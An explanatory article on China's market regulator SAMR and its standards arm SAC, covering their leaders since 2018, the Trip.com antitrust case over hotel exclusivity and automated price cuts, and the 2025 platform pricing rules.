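# The heads of China's State Administration for Market Regulation and its standards administration

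## What are SAMR and SAC, and who has led them?

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR, 国家市场监督管理总局) is the Chinese government's regulator of markets, competition and product quality. It registers companies, enforces antitrust law, polices prices and advertising, inspects food and industrial goods, and issues national standards. It uses a second name, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC, 国家标准化管理委员会), for its standards work. It brought the antitrust cases against the technology platforms Alibaba and Meituan as SAMR, and it issues China's national standards for artificial intelligence under the SAC name. Liu Guiping has headed SAMR since September 2026, when he succeeded Luo Wen. Deng Zhiyong, one of SAMR's deputy heads, also heads SAC.

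### The 2018 merger and SAMR's powers

China set up SAMR in spring 2018 as part of a wider reorganisation of party and state bodies. The Communist Party's Central Committee issued the plan, and the state news agency, 新华社, published the full text on 21 March in *中共中央印发《深化党和国家机构改革方案》* (2018).

SAMR was formed by merging three agencies. The State Administration for Industry and Commerce registered companies and supervised trade, the General Administration of Quality Supervision, Inspection and Quarantine oversaw product quality, measurement and standards, and the China Food and Drug Administration regulated food and drugs. Their responsibilities overlapped. The cabinet's older rules, 国务院办公厅's *国家质量监督检验检疫总局职能配置内设机构和人员编制规定* (2001), made the quality agency responsible for goods in production and the industry and commerce agency responsible for goods on sale, and prohibited them from checking or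 punishing the same problem twice. Antitrust enforcement was also divided: the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, handled price cases, the Ministry of Commerce reviewed mergers, and the industry and commerce agency handled most of the rest.

SAMR's founding rules, published on the central government's website as 中国政府网's *国家市场监督管理总局职能配置、内设机构和人员编制规定* (2018), took effect on 30 July 2018. Article 2 makes SAMR an agency directly under the State Council, China's cabinet, with full ministerial rank. Its director has the same rank as a minister, but SAMR is not one of the ministries that make up the cabinet, so the State Council appoints the director on its own authority. By contrast, when Xiao Yaqing, SAMR's second director, became minister of industry in August 2020, the standing committee of the national legislature had to appoint him.

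Article 3 lists SAMR's duties, a few of which give it most of its influence over technology firms. SAMR alone enforces antitrust law. It reviews mergers and acts against monopoly agreements, abuse of a dominant market position, and officials who use administrative power to restrict competition. It supervises online trade and the platforms that host it, and directs action against illegal pricing and unfair competition. It also approves mandatory national standards for release, under State Council authorisation, and draws up the recommended ones. SAMR also regulates lifts, boilers, baby formula, and weights and measures. The rules allowed its headquarters 27 departments and 805 staff, with one director and four deputies. Local market regulators do much of the daily enforcement under SAMR's guidance, while SAMR itself organises the investigation of major cases.

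The same rules describe how SAMR shares work with six other bodies, among them the police, the customs service and the agriculture ministry. The list leaves out the three agencies whose work borders on SAMR's in digital markets, so that boundary has to come from other laws and regulations, and it is less tidy. In outline:

- The NDRC makes price policy, and SAMR inspects and penalises pricing conduct.
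- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on rules for generative AI.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the technology industries and runs AI standards work of its own.

The overlap in standards work extends to personnel. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, reported on the national committee for information technology standards in *SAC/TC 28 Announces New Term at 2026 First Standards Week*. The committee is part of SAC's system, and Deng Zhiyong gave the opening remarks when its new term began on 29 May 2026. Its chair, Xiong Jijun, is a vice minister of MIIT, and a vice chair, Liu Hongsheng, is director-general of SAC's department for technical standards.

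### What SAC is

SAC is older than SAMR and was once a separate body. Rules issued by the State Council's General Office in 2001 made it a public institution under the quality agency, with the State Council's authority to run standardisation nationwide. It had its own head, who could hold vice-ministerial rank, up to four deputies, six departments and 85 staff. It approved, numbered and published national standards itself, and represented China at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

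The rules issued in July 2018 absorbed SAC into SAMR. When the merger plan came out that March, SESEC had told its European readers that SAC would come under the new regulator's management, which could have meant only a change of parent agency. Under article 2 of the rules, as published on 中国政府网, SAMR "outwardly retains the nameplate" (对外保留牌子) of SAC and of the national certification agency. SAMR's own duties include power over national standards, and the staffing article has no line for SAC employees or a SAC head.

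Two SAMR departments do SAC's work. The Standards Technology Management Department handles strategy, mandatory and recommended national standards, and the technical committees that draft them. The Standards Innovation Management Department handles the standards of industries, local governments, associations and companies, along with China's participation in ISO and IEC. SAC today is therefore a name and a set of departments inside SAMR, headed by a SAMR deputy director. Under the 2018 rules, by contrast, the drug regulator is a separate agency that SAMR manages.

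Official documents follow this closely. 国家市场监督管理总局's *中华人民共和国国家标准公告* (2026), dated 2 July 2026, names SAMR as the body approving 508 recommended national standards, with SAC in brackets after it, and lists both as signatories at the foot. If one account of a standard says "SAC approved" and another says "SAMR approved", both mean the same decision by the same agency.

### The director and the party secretary

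SAMR has two top posts. The State Council appoints the director, who heads the agency. The Communist Party's central leadership appoints the party secretary, who leads the party group, the committee of senior party members inside the agency. One person usually holds both posts, but the appointments are separate, and the party makes its appointment first.

Liu Guiping was named SAMR's party secretary before he was named its director. On 28 August 2026, an official from the party's Central Organization Department, which manages senior personnel, told a meeting of SAMR's leading officials that Liu was the new party secretary, according to the Beijing daily 新京报's *刘桂平任国家市场监管总局党组书记* (2026). The State Council announced his appointment as director five days later, on 2 September, according to Xinhua's *China appoints new head of top market regulator* (2026). Sources can therefore correctly give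 either date as the start of his leadership.

Luo Wen became party secretary of Hebei, the province around Beijing, on 31 July 2026, and the State Council removed him as SAMR's director on 10 August. SAMR then had no director for just over three weeks. The changeover in 2022 was similar. Zhang Gong had left to run the city of Tianjin by the end of May, Luo became SAMR's party secretary in June, and the State Council named him director on 8 July.

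The party at first split the posts of director and party secretary. In March 2018 Zhang Mao became director and deputy party secretary, while Bi Jingquan became party secretary and deputy director, according to the trade site Herbridge's *Names of the leading group of the State Market Regulatory Administration* (2018). Zhang had led the industry and commerce agency and Bi the food and drug agency, so the top posts went to the former heads of two of the three merged bodies. Since then, Xiao Yaqing, Zhang Gong, Luo Wen and Liu Guiping have each held both posts.

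### The directors since 2018

| Director | In office | Main posts before | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Mao | March 2018 to May 2019 | Director and party secretary of the State Administration for Industry and Commerce | – |
| Xiao Yaqing | May 2019 to August 2020 | Head of the commission that supervises central state-owned companies | Minister of industry and information technology |
| Zhang Gong | 12 August 2020 to mid-2022 | Vice president of the national trade union federation; before that vice mayor of Beijing | Mayor of Tianjin |
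| Luo Wen | 8 July 2022 to 10 August 2026 | Executive vice governor and deputy party secretary of Sichuan; before that posts at MIIT and the NDRC | Party secretary of Hebei |
| Liu Guiping | Since 2 September 2026 | Deputy party secretary of Tianjin; before that deputy governor of the central bank | In office |

The first two directors each served little more than a year, and Zhang Gong served less than two. Luo served the longest, at four years. Xiao, Zhang Gong and Luo all left because the party moved them to other senior offices, as is usual for officials at this level.

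Xiao trained as a metals engineer, ran the Aluminum Corporation of China from 2004 to 2009, and then spent seven years as a deputy secretary-general of the State Council before he took charge of the state-owned companies. His SAMR term ended in August 2020. The legislature's standing committee made him minister on 11 August, and a State Council notice dated the next day named Zhang Gong as his replacement, so biographies that date his departure from SAMR to 2021 are wrong by a year. On 28 July 2022, the party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection and the state's National Supervisory Commission placed him under investigation for suspected violations of discipline and law. That December the party expelled him. He also lost his government post and was demoted to first-level chief section member, a clerk's grade.

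Zhang Gong worked for years in Beijing's electrical equipment factories before joining the city government in 2002. He headed its development and reform commission and became vice mayor in 2012. He worked at the trade union federation for less than two years before joining SAMR. He started in Tianjin as acting mayor on 31 May 2022, after the previous mayor died suddenly.

Luo was the only director to arrive at SAMR with experience in both MIIT and the NDRC, the ministries whose work overlaps with SAMR's on prices and technical standards. He had run a research and consulting centre for the information industry before heading MIIT's planning department from 2015 and becoming a vice minister there in 2017. He moved to the NDRC as a deputy director in 2019 and to Sichuan in 2020.

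Liu, born in 1966, holds a doctorate in economics and is an alternate member of the party's Central Committee. 新京报's *刘桂平任国家市场监管总局局长* (2026) lists among his earlier posts deputy general manager of China Investment Corporation, the sovereign wealth fund, vice mayor of Chongqing, president of China Construction Bank and deputy governor of the People's Bank of China. He went to Tianjin in 2022 as executive vice mayor, serving directly under Zhang Gong, his predecessor but one at SAMR, and became the city's deputy party secretary in May 2025. The central bank post was a regulator's job, but he spent much of the rest of his career managing state financial firms or governing cities, so the headline of Caixin's *China Names Veteran Financial Regulator to Lead Market Watchdog* (2026) fits only part of his record. Since his appointment he has met Anthony Whelan, the head of the European Commission's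 competition department, according to 证券时报's *国家市场监督管理总局局长刘桂平会见欧盟委员会竞争总司总司长安东尼·惠兰*.

### The heads of SAC

SAC has changed leaders once since the merger. Tian Shihong had led it since 2013, according to SESEC's *Mr. DENG Zhiyong Nominated as New Administrator of SAC*. SAC was a separate institution when he started, and he later held the post alongside that of SAMR deputy director. SESEC credits him with pushing through the reform that led to the new Standardization Law, which China adopted in 2017 and which took effect on 1 January 2018. On 2 September 2024 the State Council removed him from both posts, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council removes official* (2024). SESEC attributes the removal to his retiring earlier than planned.

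Sources give different start dates for Deng Zhiyong because he, too, received his two offices separately. Xinhua's *State Council appoints, removes officials* (2024) reports the State Council's announcement of 28 November 2024, which made him a deputy head of SAMR and mentioned no other post. Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2025) reports the announcement of 10 February 2025 that made him head of SAC, which had formally had no head for five months. SESEC dates both appointments to November, possibly because Deng was already doing the SAC job before he was formally appointed. He met European companies about standards on 10 January 2025.

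Deng's background is almost entirely in this field. Born in 1971, he worked at the newspaper China Quality Daily and then held several posts inside the old SAC, including director of international cooperation around 2013. In October 2017 he became head of its disciplinary inspection group, and after the merger he ran SAMR's general office. SESEC noted that Tian oversaw two departments, while Deng took on six. These included the two standards departments, the product quality department and the department that supervises online trade, so one deputy director was responsible for both national standards and part of SAMR's work on platforms.

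Deng was still in post in autumn 2026, when he spoke as deputy director of SAMR and head of SAC at the official events for World Standards Day (14 October), according to the legal newspaper 法治日报's *市场监管总局等四部门联合举办世界标准日主题活动* (2026). Under him, China issued 4,929 national standards in 2025, 56 percent more than in 2024, according to Xinhua's *China's issuance of national standards up 56 pct in 2025* (2026).

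### The State Anti-Monopoly Bureau

SAMR gained another outward name, the State Anti-Monopoly Bureau (国家反垄断局), in November 2021. Until then, its antitrust unit had been one of the 27 departments in the 2018 rules. On 15 November the State Council appointed Gan Lin, already a deputy head of SAMR, to lead the unit, and the notice was the first to call it the National Anti-monopoly Bureau, Reuters reported. The bureau formally launched on 18 November.

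The new name raised the standing of the work, since the person in charge now had vice-ministerial rank, but the bureau remained part of SAMR. *中国反垄断执法年度报告 (2022)*, 国家反垄断局's first annual report under the new name, identifies the enforcing body in its foreword as "SAMR (State Anti-Monopoly Bureau)", the same formula that SAMR uses for SAC.

Gan had been a professor of agricultural studies before she entered government in 2001, and had done postdoctoral research on potatoes in Canada, according to the South China Morning Post. She was also a vice chair of the China Zhi Gong Party, one of the eight small legal parties besides the Communist Party. The State Council removed her from both government posts on 10 November 2023, according to *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (Xinhua, 2023). *China's antitrust chief Gan Lin retires from SAMR* (Li, 2023), published by the regulatory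 news service MLex, reported that she had retired.

The succession after Gan is less clear. MLex's *Meng Yang named as deputy chief of China's SAMR* records that Meng took her seat as deputy head of SAMR the following month, and from then on he acted as the senior official for competition. He led the SAMR delegation that discussed enforcement with Singapore's competition authority in September 2025 (CCS, *Bilateral meeting with China*, 2025). It is doubtful that he also inherited Gan's title as head of the national bureau. A translated news item from GMT8 Press, a weaker source than the official notices, has Meng speaking on antitrust as SAMR's deputy director and Wang Tiehan attending as director general of the Anti-Monopoly Bureau. That would mean a department-level official runs the bureau and a deputy director of SAMR supervises it. Meng's term ended on 2 September 2026, the day Liu Guiping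 became director. Pan Xiaodong replaced Meng as deputy head, and Xinhua reported no antitrust title for Pan.

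## How has SAMR used antitrust law against platforms and their algorithms?

SAMR's strongest power over platforms comes from the Anti-Monopoly Law's ban on abuse of dominance. The law allows a company to be dominant but not to use its dominance to restrict competition or impose unfair terms. SAMR fined Alibaba and Meituan under this ban in 2021 and the travel company Trip.com in July 2026. In the Trip.com case, it also had to establish how software enforced the company's demands.

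### The test for abuse of dominance

A case runs through five steps.

1. **Define the market.** SAMR decides which services compete with one another, and over what territory. A narrower market usually gives the company a larger share.
2. **Show dominance.** A dominant company can control prices or other terms, or keep rivals out. SAMR considers market share, finances, technology, how far others depend on the company and how hard it is to enter the market. If one company holds half the market, SAMR may presume dominance, and the company may try to rebut that.
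3. **Show the conduct.** Article 22 lists the banned practices. Item four covers restricting whom a trading partner may deal with, and item five covers unreasonable trading terms. Since the 2022 amendment, the article has also expressly banned abuse by means of data, algorithms, technology or platform rules.
4. **Weigh the justification.** Both items apply only to conduct without a legitimate reason, so the company can argue that it had one.
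5. **Set the penalty.** Under article 57 SAMR orders the company to stop, confiscates illegal gains and imposes a fine of 1% to 10% of the previous year's sales. Article 59 tells it to consider the nature, extent and duration of the conduct, and whether the company has undone the consequences. Article 63 allows a fine of two to five times the usual amount in exceptionally serious cases.

The last step leaves SAMR wide discretion, because the highest ordinary fine is ten times the lowest. The London law firm Slaughter and May notes in its guide *中国反垄断法发展动态* (2026) that several parts of the law remain open to interpretation, and that companies have to look to SAMR's practice, which may change.

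### Alibaba and Meituan in 2021

SAMR decided its two best-known platform cases under Zhang Gong. In April 2021 it fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, 4% of the company's annual sales in China, for barring merchants from selling on rival shopping platforms. In October it fined the food delivery platform Meituan 3.44 billion yuan, 3% of its annual sales in China, for similar demands on restaurants. Alibaba's fine was larger mostly because its sales in China were about four times Meituan's.

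SAMR confiscated no illegal gains in either case. To do so, it would have had to work out which of each company's sales resulted from the exclusivity requirement, which is hard. But JD.com, a rival of Alibaba, recovered 1 billion yuan in compensation from it in December 2023, according to Slaughter and May's *A costly trip*.

### What Trip.com required of hotels

Trip.com Group runs Ctrip (携程), China's largest online travel platform, and owns its competitor Qunar. SAMR announced an investigation on 14 January 2026 and issued its decision on 25 July. It defined the market as online hotel booking platform services in China and found that Trip.com had held more than half of it, by both transaction value and revenue, from 2020 to 2025. 首席商业评论's *携程51.79亿罚单背后，更值得思考的3个问题* (2026), citing Caixin, puts its share of transaction value at 53.5% to 59.1%. That is not far above the threshold at which SAMR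 may presume dominance, and the share would have been lower if the market had included rooms sold directly by hotels. SAMR also relied on its finding that Trip.com's ticketing and holiday businesses sent customers to its hotel pages and made users more dependent on it.

Trip.com sorted hotels into three tiers and gave each tier a different amount of traffic (visibility in the app's search results and promotions). The table combines the terms Xinhua reported with the commission rates in 虎嗅网's *携程因滥用市场支配地位被罚没51.79亿元，创OTA行业反垄断最高纪录* (2026).

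| Tier | Traffic | Requirement | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special (特牌) | Most | Sell on no rival platform | 15% |
| Gold (金牌) | Less | Charge at least 20 yuan or 5% less than on rival platforms | 12% |
| Unlabelled (无牌) | Least | Charge no more than on rival platforms | 10% |

Every tier imposed at least one of the two demands on hotels. 新京报's *反垄断亮剑！携程被罚没51亿余元，首破“全网最低价”潜规则* (2026) reported that one hotel in Anhui gave up its special label in October 2025 because the commission was too high. It became a gold hotel, which meant it no longer had to be exclusive but had to offer the lowest price.

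Hotels accepted these terms because traffic determined how many rooms they sold. A Beijing hotel told People's Daily (2026), in *从三个“第一”复盘携程垄断案始末*, that its ranking on the platform rose from below 2,000th to about 200th after it took the gold label. A hotel in Sichuan got 80% to 90% of its online orders from Trip.com. These accounts come from individual businesses with a grievance, but they are consistent with SAMR's finding that more than 90% of special-tier hotels kept to the exclusivity requirement.

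Little of that requirement was in writing. According to 虎嗅网, an early version of the agreement required special-tier hotels to sell all their online rooms through Trip.com. The company later deleted the word "all" but still demanded exclusivity. Its account managers told hotels verbally that they would lose the label if they appeared elsewhere.

### How the software enforced the terms

Trip.com's systems compared each gold or unlabelled hotel's price across platforms. If a rival was cheaper, a tool called the "price-adjustment assistant" (调价助手) lowered the price on Trip.com. Slaughter and May lists an "AI business assistant" alongside this tool, while 虎嗅网 treats that as a later name for the same tool. Both accounts describe automatic price comparison and adjustment, which does not require an advanced AI model. Staff also cut prices manually, as did another tool, 挂牌通.

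The hotel agreements let Trip.com change prices directly, and hoteliers said the assistant did so without asking them to confirm. A guesthouse worker in Yunnan said that it usually ran its checks at about 9:00, 10:00, 12:00, 14:00 and 18:00, made more changes after midnight, and had altered prices more than 100 times in a month. It only lowered prices. In 新黄河's *携程为何挨了最重的罚，原因曝光* (2026), a hotel in Jiangsu complained that Trip.com had switched the assistant on nine times without permission and that a 480-yuan holiday room ended up listed at 130 yuan. When the hotel refused the bookings, Trip.com penalised it.

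Hotels that resisted lost traffic or their label. Trip.com also took money from their "order reserve", a balance the hotels had paid into. 新黄河 gives the example of a room that costs 100 yuan on Meituan and 98 on Trip.com. The gold tier's 5% rule requires a price of 95, so Trip.com deducts the 3-yuan difference from the hotel's reserve.

SAMR needed more than contracts to prove much of this. It brought in antitrust officials from around the country, inspected Trip.com's premises and gathered evidence in more than ten provinces. The relevant records were spread over employees' devices, cloud servers and business systems. Investigators analysed more than 10,000 gigabytes of electronic data, read technical documents and the algorithms' code, and consulted outside experts. This let them compare what the tools did with Trip.com's description of them. Slaughter and May advises other platforms to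 expect the same scrutiny.

### The penalty

In its announcement of the decision, republished by 证券时报, SAMR treated the exclusivity requirement as a breach of item four and the lowest-price requirement as a breach of item five. It ordered Trip.com to stop both practices and refund about 122.8 million yuan that it had taken from hotels' order reserves. SAMR also confiscated 1.658 billion yuan in illegal gains and fined the company 3.521 billion yuan, a total of 5.179 billion yuan excluding the refund.

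SAMR fined Trip.com 3.521 billion yuan, or 7.5% of its 2025 sales in China, which SAMR put at 46.958 billion yuan. At Alibaba's rate of 4%, the fine would have been about 1.9 billion yuan, and at Meituan's 3%, about 1.4 billion. The ordinary maximum of 10% would have been about 4.7 billion. Using sales in China rather than Trip.com's worldwide net revenue of 62.4 billion yuan lowered the fine by about a quarter.

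Alibaba's fine was five times as large as Trip.com's, but as a share of sales, Trip.com's is the highest SAMR has imposed in a platform case. According to 首席商业评论, the reasons included the length of the conduct, about six years, and SAMR's inability to calculate part of the illegal gains. The second reason suggests that the fine partly replaced money SAMR could not confiscate. The number of offences may also have mattered, since Trip.com had committed two and Alibaba and Meituan one each.

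### Trip.com's defence

Trip.com argued that the lowest-price requirement gave consumers cheaper rooms and prevented free-riding, in which a hotel benefits from the platform's advertising and then offers the guest a lower price elsewhere. SAMR replied that short-term prices are not the only measure of consumer welfare. It argued that the requirement distorted competition with other platforms, took pricing decisions away from hotels and in the end harmed consumers.

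The law professor Jiao Haitao told 新黄河 that a guaranteed lowest price can leave people paying more. A hotel that must offer its lowest price on Trip.com cannot charge less on another platform, so that platform's customers lose a discount they might have had. The hotel may also raise its prices elsewhere to make up for what it loses on Trip.com. A rival platform gains little by charging hotels a lower commission, because they cannot pass the saving on in lower prices.

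The free-riding argument is stronger, since a platform pays to attract customers and loses its commission if they look there and book elsewhere. But requiring equal prices would be enough to stop that, and Trip.com required gold hotels to be at least 5% cheaper on its own site. Free-riding also doesn't explain why Trip.com changed prices without asking. The EU's Digital Markets Act bans even price parity requirements by the largest platforms, and in 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that Booking.com's parity clauses weren't automatically exempt from competition law, though it left their effects to be judged case by case.

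### The dispute over illegal gains

The 1.658 billion yuan is the commission Trip.com earned on bookings for which it had lowered the hotel's price. This was the first confiscation in a platform abuse case, and SAMR could make it because the company's own data recorded which bookings were affected. SAMR confiscated nothing for the exclusivity requirement because it could not identify the extra bookings that resulted from that requirement.

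Slaughter and May considers the method open to debate, since some guests would have booked on Trip.com without the price cut. Suppose Trip.com cuts the price of a room at a gold hotel from 100 yuan to 95. At 12%, its commission falls from 12 yuan to 11.40. Trip.com gains the whole 11.40 yuan if the guest would otherwise have booked through a rival, but loses 0.60 yuan if the guest would have booked on Trip.com at 100 yuan. SAMR's method counts 11.40 yuan as illegal gain in both cases.

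Its method is easy to apply but probably overstates what Trip.com gained from these bookings. A stricter method would require estimating what each guest would have done without the price cut, and a similar problem prevented any confiscation over exclusivity. What guests would have done will matter again if hotels sue, because the hotels would have to show their own losses, which may differ from Trip.com's gains. Yunnan's guesthouse association said long before the decision that it intended to seek compensation.

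Trip.com itself is unlikely to settle the dispute, because it accepted the decision the same day and, according to 虎嗅网, gave up its right to a hearing. It then published 19 corrective measures and promised to abolish the special and gold tiers, withdraw the price-adjustment tools, remove the contract terms that let it change prices and set up a new commission system. Its power over hotels came from how it allocated traffic, and it is less clear how it will do that without the tiers.

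### Angela Zhang's criticism

The five years between the Meituan and Trip.com decisions are relevant to a well-known criticism of Chinese regulation. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's regulation of technology companies is hierarchical in structure, volatile in process and fragile in its results. Agencies follow the priorities of the top leadership. While leaders want growth, regulators leave the companies alone and problems accumulate. When those priorities change, the agencies hurry to show that they are acting, and companies have little means of resisting. The economic damage then leads the leadership to relax, and the cycle can begin again. On this account, the swings between neglect and excess are a greater weakness than the system's general strictness or leniency.

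The history of the Trip.com case supports much of this. SAMR says the abuse began in 2020. It punished Alibaba and Meituan for exclusivity in 2021, and that same year a merchant publicly accused Trip.com of the same practice, which the company said it firmly opposed. The market regulators of Guizhou province and the city of Zhengzhou did not summon Trip.com until August and September 2025, and SAMR opened its own case the following January. By then the leadership had made "involution", its term for ruinous price competition, a priority. In its 2026 work report, the government called for antitrust enforcement against involution, and SAMR accused Trip.com of making it worse in its announcement. Investors seem to have been surprised, since Trip.com's shares fell by more than 18% in Hong Kong on the morning after the investigation became public.

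Other evidence fits Zhang's argument less well. SAMR kept bringing cases after 2021. In December 2022, under Luo Wen, it fined the academic database CNKI 5% of its sales, though CNKI is a far smaller company. From 2021 to 2025 it dealt with 369 cases of monopoly agreements, abuse of dominance and unlawful mergers, according to 经济参考报's *“十五五”时期反垄断监管着力点明确* (2026). That total combines three kinds of offence and isn't broken down by year, so it cannot show whether pressure on large platforms was steady. The Trip.com case is better evidence against Zhang. Local regulators warned the company first, SAMR then investigated for six months, and the decision dealt with specific conduct. In 2020 and 2021, by contrast, several agencies had moved against many technology companies at once.

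SAMR has also got a platform to change its practices without imposing a major fine. 法治日报 reported in July 2026 that SAMR had directed the freight platform Huolala to stop using algorithms to push down haulage rates and to drop a rule on exclusive vehicle stickers. Huolala's average commission fell from about 11% to about 9%, which SAMR expects to save drivers more than 1.3 billion yuan a year.

Zhang's account therefore explains the timing of the Trip.com case better than it explains how SAMR conducted it. A simpler reason for part of the delay is that Trip.com had little reason to give up its practices until a fine was likely. 首席商业评论 points out that official reminders and summonses carry no penalty, while the practices were closely tied to the company's largest source of revenue.

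### From Luo Wen to Liu Guiping

The Trip.com decision came six days before Luo left SAMR for Hebei. In February 2026, SAMR had issued advisory antitrust compliance guidelines that warn internet platforms against exclusivity and lowest-price requirements. Binding rules on platform pricing followed in April, and they also apply to companies without a dominant position.

Liu has inherited the job of making sure Trip.com carries out its 19 measures. His only recorded part in antitrust so far is his meeting with Whelan on 21 October. 证券时报 reported that one of his deputies, Shu Wei, led the formal competition dialogue with the EU that day.

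SAMR set out its antitrust plans for 2026 to 2030 at a press conference on 2 December. The main speaker was Wang Shizhong, head of its competition coordination department, so the statement shows the agency's policy under Liu and not necessarily his personal views. Wang promised action against platforms that use data, algorithms, capital or their own rules to commit monopoly offences, and new or revised guidelines for the platform economy. 中国新闻网's *市场监管总局：依法规制平台企业新型垄断行为* (2026) lists three practices that SAMR means to study further:

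- algorithmic collusion, in which competitors coordinate their prices through software
- lowest-price requirements, the practice it had just punished at Trip.com
- "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a young one to remove a future rival

SAMR would have to bring a different kind of case against algorithmic collusion. Trip.com's tools carried out one company's demands, so SAMR could prosecute that company for abuse of dominance. When several companies' programs settle on the same high price, the companies may not be dominant, and SAMR would have to show that their conduct amounts to a monopoly agreement.

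Wang also plans for SAMR to write rules on how it sets antitrust penalties, so that similar conduct leads to similar fines. This could make it easier to predict whether a company will be fined at Meituan's rate of 3% or Trip.com's 7.5%. SAMR is also exploring tools built on large AI models to help monitor important industries for signs of monopoly conduct.

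## What may a platform's pricing algorithm do under the rules SAMR enforces?

A platform in China may let software change its prices by the minute, charge more when demand rises and give some customers a discount. It may not secretly charge people more because it predicts from their profiles that they would pay it, force merchants to match the lowest price elsewhere, or use software to fix prices with other companies. These limits are in the Rules on Pricing Conduct of Internet Platforms (互联网平台价格行为规则), which the NDRC, SAMR and the CAC issued on 9 December 2025. The rules took effect on 10 April 2026 and run for five years.

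The three agencies published a draft in August 2025 and took comments for a month. The final text has 29 articles and mostly spells out what existing laws require, according to 环球网's *三部门联合出台新规* (2025). The rules cover platforms and the merchants on them, and Article 27 extends them to companies that sell through their own websites.

### Prices shown to consumers

Article 15 deals with differential pricing, which Chinese consumers call 大数据杀熟, roughly "using big data to fleece regulars". PPC Land's *China mandates new rules targeting platform pricing and behavioral tracking compliance* quotes the article, which bans a price difference when four conditions hold:

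- The goods or services are the same.
- The transaction conditions are the same.
- The difference is based on information such as the consumer's willingness to pay, ability to pay, preferences or habits.
- The consumer does not know about it.

Because of the last condition, the rule bans only hidden personal pricing. How much a platform has to tell the customer is unclear. A notice beside the price would probably count, but a sentence deep in the terms of service might not. Even clear disclosure may not make the pricing legal, because the Personal Information Protection Law separately bans unreasonable price differences that result from automated decisions.

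Article 8 covers prices that differ for acceptable reasons. A platform that charges different prices under different transaction conditions must display the rule prominently and keep it up to date. If prices vary with time or demand, the platform must explain which factors affect them, but it need not publish the formula. A platform that adds a changing surcharge to a fixed price must show the two amounts separately.

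### One room at two prices

In a hypothetical example, two people search for the same hotel room on the same night, at almost the same time. One sees a price of 400 yuan and the other sees 460. Whether the platform has broken the rules depends on why the prices differ.

Suppose the software identifies the second user from past bookings as someone who rarely compares prices, and for that reason charges them 60 yuan more for the same room on the same terms. If the platform does this without telling the user, all four conditions hold and the platform has broken Article 15.

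Suppose that 460 yuan is the standard price and the first user has a 60-yuan coupon for new customers. Being new is a transaction condition that the two users do not share, so Article 15 probably does not apply. The platform still has to show the coupon's rules, duration and scope under Article 10. If the software offers the coupon only to new customers whose profiles mark them as sensitive to price, two new customers would pay different amounts because of what the platform thinks they will pay. Article 15 probably would apply then, even though the difference is called a coupon.

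Demand could also have changed. If the searches were some seconds apart, a tour group might have booked ten rooms in between, and the software might have raised the price for everyone. That increase is lawful if the platform has explained its dynamic pricing under Article 8. The first user can check whether the price rose for everyone by searching again. If it did, the price should now be 460 yuan for both users, unless the platform holds quoted prices for a few minutes.

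Users can do little more by themselves than repeat a search. An investigator needs the platform's records, so Article 24 requires platforms to preserve price and transaction data, and Article 23 requires them to give regulators truthful information.

### Prices set by merchants

Under Article 5, a platform may not force merchants, openly or in disguise, to cut prices, to charge no more on the platform than elsewhere, or to turn on a system that automatically matches or lowers prices. The article lists common means of pressure, including higher fees, deposit deductions, reduced traffic and lower search rankings. Trip.com's hotel tiers and price-adjustment tools would closely fit this description. The law firm Allen & Gledhill's guide, *China's new internet platform pricing rules* (2026), notes an exception for platforms whose business model requires them to set a uniform price. Ride-hailing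 is a likely example.

A merchant may still choose to use an automatic price-matching tool, so disputes will probably be about what counts as disguised force. Most customers want a search page to put cheap hotels first, though this sends less traffic to expensive ones. Moving a hotel down the page when it offers a lower price on a rival platform looks much more like pressure. The platform could reply that it is steering customers away from a bad deal, and Article 5 does not define how ordinary ranking differs from punishment.

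Article 14 bans selling below cost to drive out competitors or monopolise a market, and bans platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost. It makes exceptions for fresh, seasonal and overstocked goods. It may also allow services that have long been free to users, if they promote innovation and improve long-term welfare. A platform that imposes price matching on its merchants risks forcing them to sell below cost, because a program that follows a rival's price down can easily go below what the merchant paid.

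### Collusion and internal checks

Article 16 bans companies from using platform rules, data or algorithms to collude and manipulate market prices. It would cover hotels that agree to use the same program to keep their rates high. It is less likely to cover programs that reach the same high price only by reacting to each other, because the article requires collusion.

Article 24 requires each platform to run an internal compliance system for pricing. Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation rules on internet platform pricing behaviour* summarises the duties, which include a public channel for complaints about prices and a "price supervisor" system to monitor the platform's own conduct. The platform must also register its pricing algorithms where the law requires it and cooperate with the CAC's security assessments.

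Cheng's *China moves to rein in algorithmic pricing with new platform rules* describes a shift from punishing violations to examining how pricing algorithms work. Article 24 partly supports that reading. It lets regulators learn more about an algorithm before anything goes wrong, but it does not require platforms to get their pricing models approved before using them.

### Who enforces the rules, and the fines

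Article 23 lets all three agencies remind, warn and summon companies, each within its own field, and lets offices at provincial level or above investigate how a company operates. SAMR and the local market regulators inspect companies and punish violations. The CAC handles algorithm registration and security, and the NDRC handles price policy. In the hotel example, a local market regulator would investigate the 60-yuan gap, and the CAC would become involved if the platform had failed to register the algorithm.

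The rules ban the conduct itself, so SAMR does not have to define a market or prove dominance. It can therefore build a case much more quickly than the one against Trip.com, and it can act against small platforms too. But the rules rely on older laws for their fines, most of which are low.

| Law | Conduct | Fine | Dominance required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Monopoly Law | Abuse of dominance | 1% to 10% of the previous year's sales | Yes |
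| E-commerce Law | Unreasonable restrictions on merchants | Up to 2 million yuan | No |
| Anti-Unfair Competition Law | Forcing merchants to sell below cost | 50,000 to 2 million yuan | No |
| Price Law | Price collusion, predatory pricing and other listed offences | Up to five times the illegal gains | No |

The NDRC based merchants' freedom to set prices on Article 35 of the E-commerce Law, according to gmt8press' *Officials in charge of the National Development and Reform Commission answered questions* (2025). A platform that breaks Article 5 of the pricing rules therefore faces a fine of at most 2 million yuan under that law. For Trip.com, the maximum fine would be about 0.004% of a year's sales in China, and its antitrust fine was about 1,760 times as large.

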